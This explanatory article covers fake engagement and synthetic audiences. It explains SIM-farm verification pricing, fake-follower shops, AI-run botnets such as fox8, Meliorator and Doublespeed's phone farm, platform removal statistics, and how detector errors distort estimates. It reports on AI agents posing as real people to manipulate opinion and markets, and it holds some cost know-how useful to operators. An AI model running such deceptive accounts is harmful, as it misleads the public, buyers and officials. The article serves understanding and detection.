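# Synthetic audiences and fake engagement generated by AI agents

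## What are synthetic audiences and fake engagement?

Fake engagement means views, likes, follows, shares, comments, ratings or streams that do not come from a real person's own interest. A synthetic audience is a group of AI-run accounts or simulated respondents that stands in for a crowd, sometimes openly and sometimes to deceive. Both matter because platforms, buyers and officials use counts and ratings, called engagement signals, to infer what people value. Much of these signals' influence comes from social proof, the tendency to take other people's apparent choices as evidence of what is good or true.

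Programmers rely on one such signal every day. GitHub, the website where most open-source software is developed, shows how many users have "starred" each project, either to express approval or to find it again later. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with 111 stars whose front page made it look like a blockchain application. Anyone who ran the code set off a hidden script that stole their cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that at least 109 of the stars were fake.

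An inflated star count is good evidence that somebody tried to mislead, but much weaker evidence that anybody was influenced. Many studies find that developers consult star counts when they choose software, although the counts correlate only moderately with actual use. A study by He and colleagues found that fake stars promoted a project for less than two months and then became a liability. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), an experiment that altered star counts, reports no impact on downloads.

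### What makes engagement fake

Engagement can be fake even when humans produce it. In GitHub's black market for stars, some sellers use bots, but users also form groups to star one another's projects, and companies have given gifts in return for stars. Because none of these stars reflects real appreciation or use, He and colleagues class them all as fake. YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* similarly considers engagement legitimate when "a human user's primary intent is to authentically interact with the content". The policy therefore bans offers to swap subscriptions, even between two human creators.

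Engagement can be genuine even when a business has paid to attract it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counts followers and likes as fake if they come from bots, hijacked accounts, accounts with no real individual behind them, or accounts opened with another person's details without that person's consent. It also counts any others that do not reflect a real person's or organisation's activities, opinions or experiences. But a business may hire influencers to recommend its page, and the followers who arrive are genuine because they are real people who chose to follow.

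A 2026 dispute in pop music fell on this boundary. The heads of Chaotic Good Projects, a marketing company, said in an interview that they post from enough accounts to "simulate the idea that the song is trending". According to DW's *Fake TikTok fans and pop music's 'unethical' marketing* (2026), the company ran those accounts across thousands of iPhones. NPR's *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (2026) reports a milder account, given later by the singer of the rock band Geese, one of the company's clients. According to the singer, the band's label said it had paid for reposts of concert clips, but not for invented fans or bot comments. If that is right, the clips were real, and so were many of the people who then watched them, but the reposts inflated the number of people who had apparently thought the clips worth posting. On the definition used here, the reposts were fake engagement, but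 the views from curious listeners were not.

### Bots, sockpuppets, agents and crowds

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. The definition in *Social Bots* (2017) already included accounts that people steer some of the time. A sockpuppet is a false identity that a person operates by hand. Writers have also used that word for automated accounts, but *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) proposed keeping it for manual ones. It can be unclear whether an account "really" belongs to a person or a program. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) discusses the example of an account that hackers capture and absorb into an automated "bot army".

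An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as posting, browsing or buying, with little human input. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds that agents use tools and adapt to changing circumstances. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write and answer in natural language. Older bots followed a script, whereas an agent can read a thread, decide whether a reply would advance its goal, and try another approach if nobody answers. An AI swarm is a group of agents with lasting identities that coordinate toward one goal while varying what they say. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns about such swarms.

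Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means making a paid or organised campaign look like spontaneous public support. It doesn't require software. Platforms more often use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which means accounts working together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Coordination alone does not make behaviour inauthentic, because strangers often act alike without any plan. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives memes and viral hashtags as examples. The researchers could label accounts in their data on the 2019 British election as coordinated, but could not establish whether the accounts were authentic.

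Some synthetic audiences deceive nobody, because the people who use them know they are simulated. Researchers prompt a language model to answer questions as a particular kind of person, repeat this for many invented people, and tabulate the results. Each simulated person is called a synthetic respondent, and a collection of them is called a "silicon sample". *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) lists uses including estimating opinion, market research and testing draft questionnaires, and notes that Esomar, a trade body for market researchers, now publishes guidance for buyers. Clients can still draw wrong conclusions from a panel they know is simulated. Tigre and Souto (2026) warn in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* that a panel can reproduce a survey's overall result while reversing the pattern among subgroups.

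### Automated, AI-written and deceptive

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating three properties as one. Software may or may not operate an account. An AI system may or may not have written the words. And the activity may or may not mislead people about who is acting and why. These vary separately:

| Case | Automated? | AI-written? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather account that posts each morning's forecast on a schedule | Yes | No | No |
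| A traveller who polishes a true hotel review with a chatbot | No | Yes | No |
| A worker who takes money to type praise for a hotel they never visited | No | No | Yes |
| A panel of simulated shoppers, labelled as such | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI agent that poses as a satisfied guest | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The distinction matters for measurement because researchers often use a "bot score", an estimate of how automated an account is, as a stand-in for dishonesty. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) explains that the score flags harmless bots that declare themselves and misses human trolls.

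Reviews raise the same problem with text. Some non-native English speakers use AI to get the wording of truthful reviews right, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* Amazon and Trustpilot said they would accept AI help if the review reflects a genuine experience, while Yelp requires reviewers to write their own copy. An honest review written with AI may therefore be acceptable on one site and a violation on another. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 AI-generated reviews in 2024 (Tripadvisor, 2025), but these did not necessarily describe invented hotel stays.

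### Why a count carries information

A stranger's like is some evidence of interest because it takes effort, if only a click, and people seldom spend effort on things they do not care about. A review takes longer, and a considered letter to a planning authority may take an evening. The effort also makes large counts harder to fake, since writing a thousand such letters could take a thousand evenings.

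The other reason is that people act fairly independently. One guest had a noisy room and another arrived in a good mood, but across many guests such accidents tend to cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically in 1785 that if jurors judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a 1992 extension of the theorem by Ladha, in which positive correlation between voters weakens this result by reducing the effective number of independent votes.

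Statisticians have a measure for this loss. The effective sample size is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. Take n opinions, each with variance σ², and let r be the average correlation between them. The variance of their average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent opinions it would be just σ²/n. The extra factor is the "design effect", which *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. Dividing by it gives

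**effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

For 1,000 opinions and r = 0.01, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or 10.99, so the opinions are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. At r = 0.05, the denominator is 50.95 and the equivalent number falls to about 20. Collecting more opinions of the same kind barely helps because this number can never exceed 1/r. Even a million opinions at r = 0.05 are equivalent to only about 20 independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about votes that are either right or wrong, where adding voters never reduces the uncertainty in the average to zero if the correlation persists.

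Even correlations as small as 0.01 and 0.05 can result from one operator controlling many accounts. Suppose 900 people answer independently, and a single operator has another 100 accounts all give the same answer. In about one of every hundred pairs of accounts, both belong to the operator, which makes the average correlation roughly 0.01. Controlling about 224 of the 1,000 accounts would raise it to 0.05. Most of the opinions are still genuine, but nobody can tell which ones. Anyone who could identify and remove the operator's 100 accounts in the first case would be left with 900 independent answers.

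The formula measures lost precision but not bias, so it does not show how far 100 identical five-star ratings pull an average upward. Real crowds also never reach r = 0, because people read earlier reviews and follow the same news. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that a crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen member is often modest, and that the idea's reputation may partly reflect selective attention to striking successes.

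### How AI removes both conditions

With a language model, a person can produce detailed and novel reviews "with almost no work", in the words of ABC News. Copying and pasting was already easy, but the copies were recognisable. Until recently, a thousand differently worded comments suggested a thousand writers, because varying the wording took effort. Now it takes almost none, so varied wording is weak evidence of how many people are involved.

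AI-run accounts may not be independent of each other, for two reasons. Accounts run by one operator share that operator's aim, whatever their names and styles. AI systems also tend to agree without being told to, because they learn from overlapping data, have similar designs and go through similar tuning. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items and found their verdicts worth about two independent votes. It estimated that no panel of the models then current could exceed about 2.6, however large. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap, with an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges. Those ten were still worth only about 3.5 independent votes, and sixteen judges were worth 4.7.

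These experiments used test questions with known or agreed answers, so their numbers do not carry over directly to opinions about hotels or politicians. If anything, they may overstate how independent a fake crowd's errors are, since the whole crowd can run on a single model. Giving each account a different persona would make the answers more varied, but would not necessarily make the errors independent. Letting the accounts talk to one another may make their errors even less independent. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) starts from earlier findings that language-model agents conform when they interact.

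### From click farms to language models

People faked popularity long before they had computers. In the payola scandal of the late 1950s, American disc jockeys took cash and gifts for playing certain records, and in the 1990s, according to DW, record companies bribed shop staff to scan the same CDs repeatedly. Online, click farms hired low-paid workers to click on advertisements and like pages. Software soon automated the clicking. Clickbot.A, discovered in May 2006, spread from about 100 infected computers to more than 100,000 within a month and used them to click on paid advertisements. Social networks then created a market for followers. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) describes fake accounts that followed one another so that none would stand out for having no followers, and one American seller, Devumi, supplied more than 200 million fake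 followers before it closed. Political operators reportedly employed hundreds of bloggers in a "troll factory" outside St Petersburg. Simple bots cost less than human crews but were less convincing, because they posted identical text at the same moment. Language models ease that trade-off. The Transparency Company, which looks for fake reviews, began to see large numbers of AI-generated ones in mid-2023, and the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* presents a study by Yang and Menczer of a network of social bots that used AI.

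### The signals at stake

A study of GitHub by He and colleagues opens with a remark by the social scientist Donald T. Campbell that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Fakers therefore target counts that affect decisions, such as those behind rankings. A burst of stars can lift a project onto GitHub's trending page, and a burst of plays can move a song up a chart. The US rule on fake influence covers the counts that the public uses to judge someone's standing, including followers, views, saves and reposts. JD Supra's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators* notes that the regulator deliberately excluded hidden metrics used only by a platform's algorithm.

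Ratings influence what people buy, so fake ones harm honest competitors as well as buyers. *Accountability Gaps in the Fake Follower Market* (Kalameyets, Owens and colleagues, 2026) describes a professional trade in likes, followers and reviews that skews consumer choice and undermines legitimate advertising. Where a platform or advertiser pays by the view, click or stream, faking the count takes money directly. "Invalid traffic" is the advertising industry's term for views and clicks it should not pay for.

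Polls and public consultations consist of people's responses, so there is no separate product to inspect. By contrast, a song with fake plays can still be good, and listeners can find out by playing it. A government office that receives 10,000 letters about a proposed rule has to work out how many people wrote them before it can say anything about what the public thinks.

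## How is fake engagement made and sold?

Sellers of fake engagement need accounts to produce it, and most platforms require a phone number to open one. Some businesses rent out phone numbers, some open accounts in bulk, and others run the websites where the public buys likes, followers and comments. The software that operates the accounts is also sold, and language models have changed it more than any other part of the trade.

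### Phone numbers and verification codes

Platforms typically text a one-time code to each new user's phone and ask them to enter it, to check that a human is signing up. This also makes each extra account more expensive, since phone numbers cost money. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes "farms" of thousands of SIM cards, the chips that give phones their numbers. The farms' operators openly sell these verifications.

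Disposable phone numbers, which let people receive texts without giving out their own number, serve the same purpose. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that nearly 80% of the messages collected from such numbers contained a one-time code. Some operators of these numbers appeared to have strong ties to sellers of already verified accounts.

A police raid in October 2025 gave a rare view of a SIM farm's size. Officers seized 1,200 SIM-box devices and 40,000 active SIM cards, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. Fraudsters had used the farm to set up almost 50 million fake accounts, or about 1,250 for each seized card. The true number per card is probably lower, because a farm can replace its cards over time.

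Verifying several accounts with one SIM card makes each account much cheaper to verify. *Identity Amortization* (2026) gives an example using older prices that Thomas and colleagues published for Google accounts, with a verification code at 14 cents and a SIM card bought in bulk at 14 to 42 cents. A code verifies one account. The paper assumes that a card can verify five, because 58% of the abusive accounts were in groups of five or more that shared a phone number. Even the most expensive card then costs 8.4 cents per account, less than a code. The same card can also open accounts on hundreds of other platforms.

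### The Cambridge index

The best price data come from *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Its Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the daily price of text-message verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including social networks, dating apps, cryptocurrency exchanges, ride-hailing services and shops.

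The researchers identified seventeen vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses data from four of them at a time. A script collects each vendor's prices and stock (the number of verifications for sale). According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index averages the prices, giving more weight to those with more stock behind them. The stock figures may be unreliable because they come from the vendors, and the researchers suspect that several resell other vendors' verifications, so the same ones could be counted twice.

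In the year to July 2025, the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

Quality also affects the price. Vendors can buy thousands of virtual numbers cheaply from companies that serve businesses, but many platforms now recognise and block them. Numbers on physical SIM cards from ordinary phone companies are much harder to tell apart from those of normal customers. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and more than 90% with another. At 21%, a buyer needs almost five attempts per account on average, so a low list price can mislead unless the vendor refunds failures.

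Prices also vary by platform. The global average price was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 for Amazon. Telegram and WhatsApp were far more expensive, at $0.89 and $1.02.

These prices cover only one part of a campaign. The index does not track a campaign's total cost or how many accounts people then use.

### Do the election price rises show political demand?

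A study of eight platforms covered the 30 days before 61 national elections, held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The study found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

They suggest that influence operations caused the rises. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, and a foreign one could expose an impostor, so an operator needs numbers from the country that is voting. Most readers won't notice if a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia, so demand for Facebook accounts can spread across the world's cheapest suppliers.

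That account fits the pattern well, but nobody observed the buyers. Phone companies or platforms may also tighten their checks before a vote, which would raise prices by shrinking supply. Scammers who exploit election news would add to demand without trying to influence votes. The index also weights prices by stock, so it can rise when the cheapest numbers sell out, even if no vendor has raised a price.

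Sales figures would help show whether extra demand or a shortage caused the price rises, since extra demand should increase sales and a shortage should reduce them. COTSI records vendors' remaining stock, not their sales. The data may also miss the most capable political buyers, because Dek notes that state-level actors often rely on their own closed infrastructure. The price rises are therefore decent evidence that local numbers become scarcer before elections, but weaker evidence of who wants them. The rises are also small, at about 11 cents per account on Telegram and 15 cents on WhatsApp.

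### Accounts, shops and payment

Vendors can use verified numbers to produce accounts in bulk. According to the University of Cambridge, small vendors broker existing accounts or create and "farm" new ones by hand, while the largest take bulk orders and offer customer support. Buyers can also get accounts that already have followers. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) explains that established accounts appeal to scammers because they look legitimate, save the work of attracting an audience, and are harder for platforms to identify.

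Most customers want engagement rather than accounts, and they buy it from "social media marketing panels", websites that sell followers, likes and other signals for many platforms. *DarkGram* (2024) looked at 680 posts from 68 channels on the messaging app Telegram that advertised such services. The channels featured 4,051 websites, which offered to boost engagement on 51 platforms. To win customers' trust, 39 channels posted images as "proof" of successful orders, and some gave away free samples.

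Fake engagement services come in two main kinds, which *ABOME* (2021) calls "premium" and "freemium". Premium services charge money, while customers of freemium services earn engagement by engaging with other customers' posts. Freemium services, like GitHub's star-swapping groups, can run on real people with real accounts.

Webshops that sell fake engagement are easy to find through ordinary search engines. *Fake Likes, Real Risks* (Sergeeva, 2025) draws on an analysis of 881 webshops aimed at the European Union and interviews with 15 social media marketing experts, and it reports major gaps between what the shops promised and what they delivered. In a follow-up, Kalameyets and colleagues scanned 30,000 search results across 24 countries and identified more than 2,000 shops. The higher count does not mean that the market more than doubled, because the second study covered more countries and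 search results. Prices varied widely, and many shops used mainstream payment processors.

A widely repeated figure of 58,000 fake-follower purchases comes from the FTC's case against Devumi, a defunct follower seller, announced in October 2019. The FTC alleged that Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers and made more than 32,000 sales of YouTube views and 4,000 of YouTube subscribers. In August 2026, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan used the figure in the headline of *سوق الشعبية الوهمية.. 58 ألف عملية شراء لمتابعين مزيفين* (2026), which attributes it to the Devumi case. The figure counts one company's past orders, each of which could include thousands of followers, and doesn't measure the market in 2026.

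### What engagement costs in 2026

*Fake engagement* (2026), by the privacy software company Surfshark, compares list prices collected in August 2026. Because they come from only two sellers, they give a rough idea of retail prices and may not be typical of thousands of shops.

| Type of engagement | Advertised price per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Views | $1.40 on TikTok to $6.70 on YouTube |
| Likes | About $10 to $25 |
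| Followers | $14 to $20 on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and X; $78 on YouTube |
| Shares | $17 on YouTube to $68 on TikTok |
| Positive comments | $93 on YouTube, $104 on Instagram, $140 on TikTok, $287 on Facebook |

On TikTok, a comment costs 100 times as much as a view. Surfshark did not study the sellers' costs, but comments are probably more expensive because they take more work and carry more risk. A view only requires a device to load a video, often without logging in. A follow requires an account, and each account can follow the same person only once, so a thousand followers take a thousand accounts. A comment requires an account and some text, which stays on the page for readers and moderators to examine, and clumsy text can expose both the account and the customer.

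These sellers ask for 9 to 29 cents per comment, but a language model can write a short one for a tiny fraction of a cent, so the writing can no longer explain much of the price. The sellers may be paying human writers, covering the loss of banned accounts, or keeping a large margin. Comments already cost far more than views before AI text became cheap. COTSI cites a NATO-affiliated experiment from 2022–23 in which €10 bought either 90,000 views or 200 comments.

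Follower prices suggest that sellers reuse accounts. A follower on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram or X costs 1.4 to 2 cents, but verifying an account on those platforms cost about 8 to 11 cents in the Cambridge data. A seller who paid that much would have to sell follows from each account to at least four customers, and perhaps eight, to recover the verification cost alone. Sellers who used hijacked accounts or like-for-like exchanges would need fewer customers.

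### What a language model adds

A language model does not remember earlier requests on its own, so running an account takes additional software. The operator needs a persona for each account, with a name, home town, opinions and writing style. The software stores what the account has said. With each request, it gives the model the relevant parts of that history and the conversation the account is joining, so that the reply fits. A coordinating program decides which accounts should act, when, and toward what goal. Older botnets also had personas and coordinating programs, but they did not write replies to fit each conversation.

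An early example was "fox8", a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that Yang and Menczer of the Observatory on Social Media described in 2023. Its operator had carelessly let some accounts automatically post ChatGPT's refusals, which often included the phrase "as an AI language model". The researchers searched for that phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. They checked 100 and judged that 76 probably belonged to humans sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and the researchers used those links to find the rest of the network.

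The fox8 accounts used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. On average, 26% of an account's tweets were original, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. Each account followed 13 or 14 of the others, and they were about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as accounts in a comparison group of people interested in AI. In some of the refusals, ChatGPT explained that it couldn't browse Twitter to read a particular tweet, which suggests that the operator was using it to write replies. The accounts' activities were so similar that Yang and Menczer suspected that a single program chose each account's next action at random, with fixed probabilities. If so, conventional software coordinated the accounts, using ChatGPT to write their text.

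Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so the operator may have bought or hijacked them, but the study does not establish where they came from. They averaged only 74 followers each, so well-written text had not brought them a large audience. The network may be unrepresentative, since a more careful operator would have filtered out the refusals.

The Russian program Meliorator shows more of how fake accounts are managed. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 social media accounts connected with the software. According to court documents, a deputy editor-in-chief at the state-run broadcaster RT had organised its development. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes how it worked.

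Operators used a control panel with one tab for "souls", which were false identities, and another for "thoughts", which were prepared actions. To create a soul, the operator selected some characteristics, and the software filled in the rest, including a location, political views and a biography. One soul or a whole group could then carry out a thought, such as liking, sharing or commenting on a post. The accounts came in three types. Those with full profiles did most of the posting, and near-empty ones mainly liked existing posts. The third type, built from collected data to look as authentic as possible, gained followers and repeated other accounts' messages.

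Much of Meliorator is conventional automation, although officials called it "AI-enhanced". For example, the program could answer private messages but generally avoided them so it would not have to respond in real time. Neither fox8 nor Meliorator provides clear evidence of accounts that remembered earlier conversations with people.

### Commercial phone farms

By 2025, Doublespeed, an American startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was openly telling customers that they could "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reports that AI generated the accounts and their posts, and a human did the last 5% of the work as "touch up". The company said it ran the accounts on physical devices so that its content would appear human to the platforms' algorithms.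 Futurism's *Spam as Service* reports a price of $1,500 to $7,500 a month.

A hacker then broke into the company's systems and described them to reporters. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reported in December 2025 that the hacker could take control of more than 1,000 smartphones. Wilkins's *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram* reported that the hacker also shared a list of over 400 TikTok accounts. About half were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. One account, "Chloe Davis", had uploaded about 200 posts in which an AI-generated woman promoted a massage roller. A hacker broke in again in April 2026, and 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reported that the company was using AI to write comments as well as to make influencers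 and videos.

The leaked list is good evidence that the accounts existed and what they advertised. It doesn't reveal how many massage rollers they sold.

Other advertisers have used similar accounts. The News International's *Temu ads used 73% fake influencers, research finds* (2026) reports on research into the top 100 creators promoting the shopping site Temu on Meta's platforms. The researchers judged 73 of them to be fake accounts pushing AI-generated content. The headline's 73% is a share of these top creators, and the share of all Temu's ads may differ. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 23 accounts with AI-generated personas promoting a gambling website to more than two million combined followers. Instagram removed 21 of the accounts.

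### Which costs AI has lowered

The cost of one fake comment can be written as

**cost per comment = a/n + w**

where *a* is the cost of obtaining and running an account, *n* is the number of comments it posts before the platform removes it, and *w* is the cost of writing each one. Language models have brought *w* close to zero, even when every comment has to be different. Image and video generators have done much the same for faces and product demonstrations.

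AI has changed *a* far less. An account still needs a phone number or another way to get past registration. Meliorator's accounts used email addresses on the two domains that the FBI later seized. An account also needs a network address that the platform hasn't blocked, and Dek says that some platforms ban addresses after a failed registration. Doublespeed used AI to produce its influencers but still ran more than 1,000 phones.

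AI could still make each account more productive. For example, a 10-cent account that posts 10 comments before the platform removes it adds one cent to the cost of each comment. If better writing let the account survive for 100 comments, it would add only a tenth of a cent, even with phone numbers at the same price. Neither the Cambridge index nor Surfshark's survey measures how long accounts last, so the size of this effect is unknown.

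For now, local rules and phone prices can affect the cost of an account more than AI has. At average prices, a thousand verifications cost about $100 for the UK and $4,930 for Japan.

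## How much engagement is fake, and how much do platforms remove?

Nobody knows what share of the world's likes, follows and comments is fake. Platforms count the fake accounts they remove, but they can't count the ones they miss. Outside researchers use software to identify likely fake accounts, and its errors can badly distort their totals. Security companies measure how much web traffic comes from software, but that traffic includes search engines indexing pages and programs checking that websites work, and it excludes the people working in click farms.

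It is easier to find out how many accounts platforms remove, and what happens to fake engagement that researchers buy themselves.

### What the removal figures count

Facebook publishes the largest numbers. Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026). Earlier figures are in Meta's previous report in the series and its submission to a committee of British MPs (Meta, 2026).

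| Quarter | Fake Facebook accounts acted against | Estimated fake share of users |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 1.4 billion | – |
| January–March 2025 | 1.0 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| April–June 2025 | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| July–September 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| October–December 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

Each year, Facebook removes far more fake accounts than it has at any one time. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) reports yearly totals that VAB, a trade body for video advertising, compiled from Meta's data. In 2019, Facebook acted against 6.5 billion fake accounts and averaged 2.43 billion monthly users. If 5% of those users were fake, Facebook had about 120 million fake users at a time and removed more than 50 times that number over the year. It must have removed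 most of them too quickly for them to do much.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company detects millions of fake accounts within minutes of their creation. It also blocks millions of attempts to create accounts each day, but doesn't include these in its count of fake accounts removed. A spammer caught five minutes after signing up is counted, and may be counted again after creating another account. Removals could therefore fall because Meta got better at blocking sign-ups.

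Meta's definition of a fake account is also broader than the one used here, because it includes personal profiles that represent a business or a pet. A pet's profile breaks Facebook's rules, but the likes it gives may well reflect the owner's real interests.

Meta told the MPs that its systems had found 99.9% of the fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025 before any user reported them. The percentage covers only accounts that Meta acted on, so it would be the same however many fake accounts the company missed.

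The totals count every account equally, however much harm it did. In the same submission, Meta described disrupting six networks of coordinated inauthentic behaviour from Iran, Russia, China and Pakistan. Together they had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 Facebook pages and 704 Instagram accounts, too few to make a visible difference to a count in the hundreds of millions.

Counts can also differ greatly between similar-sounding categories. *Meta cracks down on Facebook content fraud, deletes 500,000 accounts* (Akintaro, 2025) reports that Meta took action against about 500,000 accounts for "spammy behavior or fake engagement" in the first half of 2025. In the same six months, Meta acted against about 1.7 billion fake accounts, more than 3,000 times as many.

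None of these totals separates AI-run accounts from other fakes. In a threat report, Meta (2026) describes one network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated posts to attract engagement and find targets for gift-card fraud, but the network's size does not show what share of all fake accounts use AI.

### How reliable is the 5% estimate?

For most purposes, the estimated share of users who are fake is more useful than the number of removals. Facebook estimated that fake accounts made up 4–5% of monthly users in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok discovers ‘covert influence operation’ targeting Ireland* (2023). That share has stayed fairly stable, while yearly removals have ranged from 2.6 billion to 6.5 billion.

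The rise in fake accounts' share of Meta's users from 3% to 5% during 2025 is hard to interpret because Meta switched from counting monthly users to counting daily users halfway through the year. If fake accounts log in more often than people do, the switch alone would raise their share.

Meta estimates how common rule violations are by having samples of content or accounts labelled, so changes in labelling can look like changes in behaviour. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. Fake accounts are harder to recognise than nudity, especially if they have plausible histories and well-written posts. Meta's estimate for fake accounts could therefore stay at 4–5% while the number of convincing ones grew.

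### TikTok and other platforms

TikTok's removals also vary widely. It removed about 77 million fake accounts worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, according to HapaKenya's *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement* (2025). Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026) reports 147.7 million for the fourth quarter. The number fell to 86.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026). This drop of about 40% could mean that attackers made fewer accounts, that TikTok blocked more at sign-up, or that it had removed an unusually large botnet the quarter before.

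The company that took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026 counts followers as well as accounts. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*, reports its figures for April to June:

- 14.6 million fake accounts removed
- 64.8 million spam accounts prevented
- 781.4 million fake followers removed
- 403.2 million fake follow requests prevented

These figures suggest that about two-thirds of the fake follows TikTok caught had already gone through, although some of those may date from earlier quarters. TikTok also removed about 54 fake followers for every fake account it removed. This fits the price evidence that sellers use each account for many customers, but it isn't a reliable average number of follows per account because TikTok can remove a follow without removing the account behind it.

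TikTok's removals had risen since the previous quarter. Hutchinson points out that spammers may have become more interested in the platform or its detection may have improved. In September 2025, TikTok (2025) reported that removals of fake followers had dropped back to their historical trend while removals of fake likes had risen.

Other platforms disclose less. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) found that X had published no enforcement figures since a report covering 2024. Meta provided counts for Facebook but not Instagram, and YouTube and Bluesky published only partial annual figures.

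### Why an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Outsiders usually estimate the fake share by running a sample of accounts through a detector. The detector's sensitivity is the share of fake accounts it catches, and its specificity is the share of genuine accounts it clears. Even if it scores 95% on both, its results depend heavily on how many of the accounts are fake.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts and 5% of them, or 500, are fake. A detector catches 95% of these, which is 475. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 genuine accounts, which is another 475. It flags 950 accounts in total, or 9.5%, and half of them belong to real people. A researcher who published 9.5% as the share of fake accounts would report nearly double the true share.

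When fakes are rarer, a larger share of flags are wrong. If only 1% of accounts were fake, the same detector would flag 95 fake accounts and 495 genuine ones, so about five out of six flags would be mistakes. For nine out of ten flags to be correct on the platform with 5% fakes, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.4%.

The risk of mistaken enforcement is one reason for platforms to be cautious about automatic bans. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the company's "enforcement precision", a measure of how often its enforcement is correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Those averages cover many kinds of violation, so the figure for fake accounts could be higher or lower.

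Researchers can correct for a detector's errors if they know how common the errors are. Let *p* be the true share of fake accounts. The flagged share consists of the fakes that the detector catches and the genuine accounts that it gets wrong:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

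In the example, this is (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.045 / 0.9, which correctly gives 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The correction gives the share of accounts that are fake, but it can't identify which flagged accounts are real people.

### Applying the correction to a published claim

The study by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that uses its own software to look for fake accounts. Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles that discussed the September 2025 incursion of Russian drones into Polish airspace. It classed 22% of the profiles, or about 800, as inauthentic, and said these deflected blame from Russia and undermined trust in Poland's leaders.

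The analysis gives no sensitivity or specificity, so nobody can calculate the corrected share. But it is possible to see how much it depends on the missing numbers:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if the detector flags 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 21.4% |
| 95% | 95% | 18.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 3.3% |
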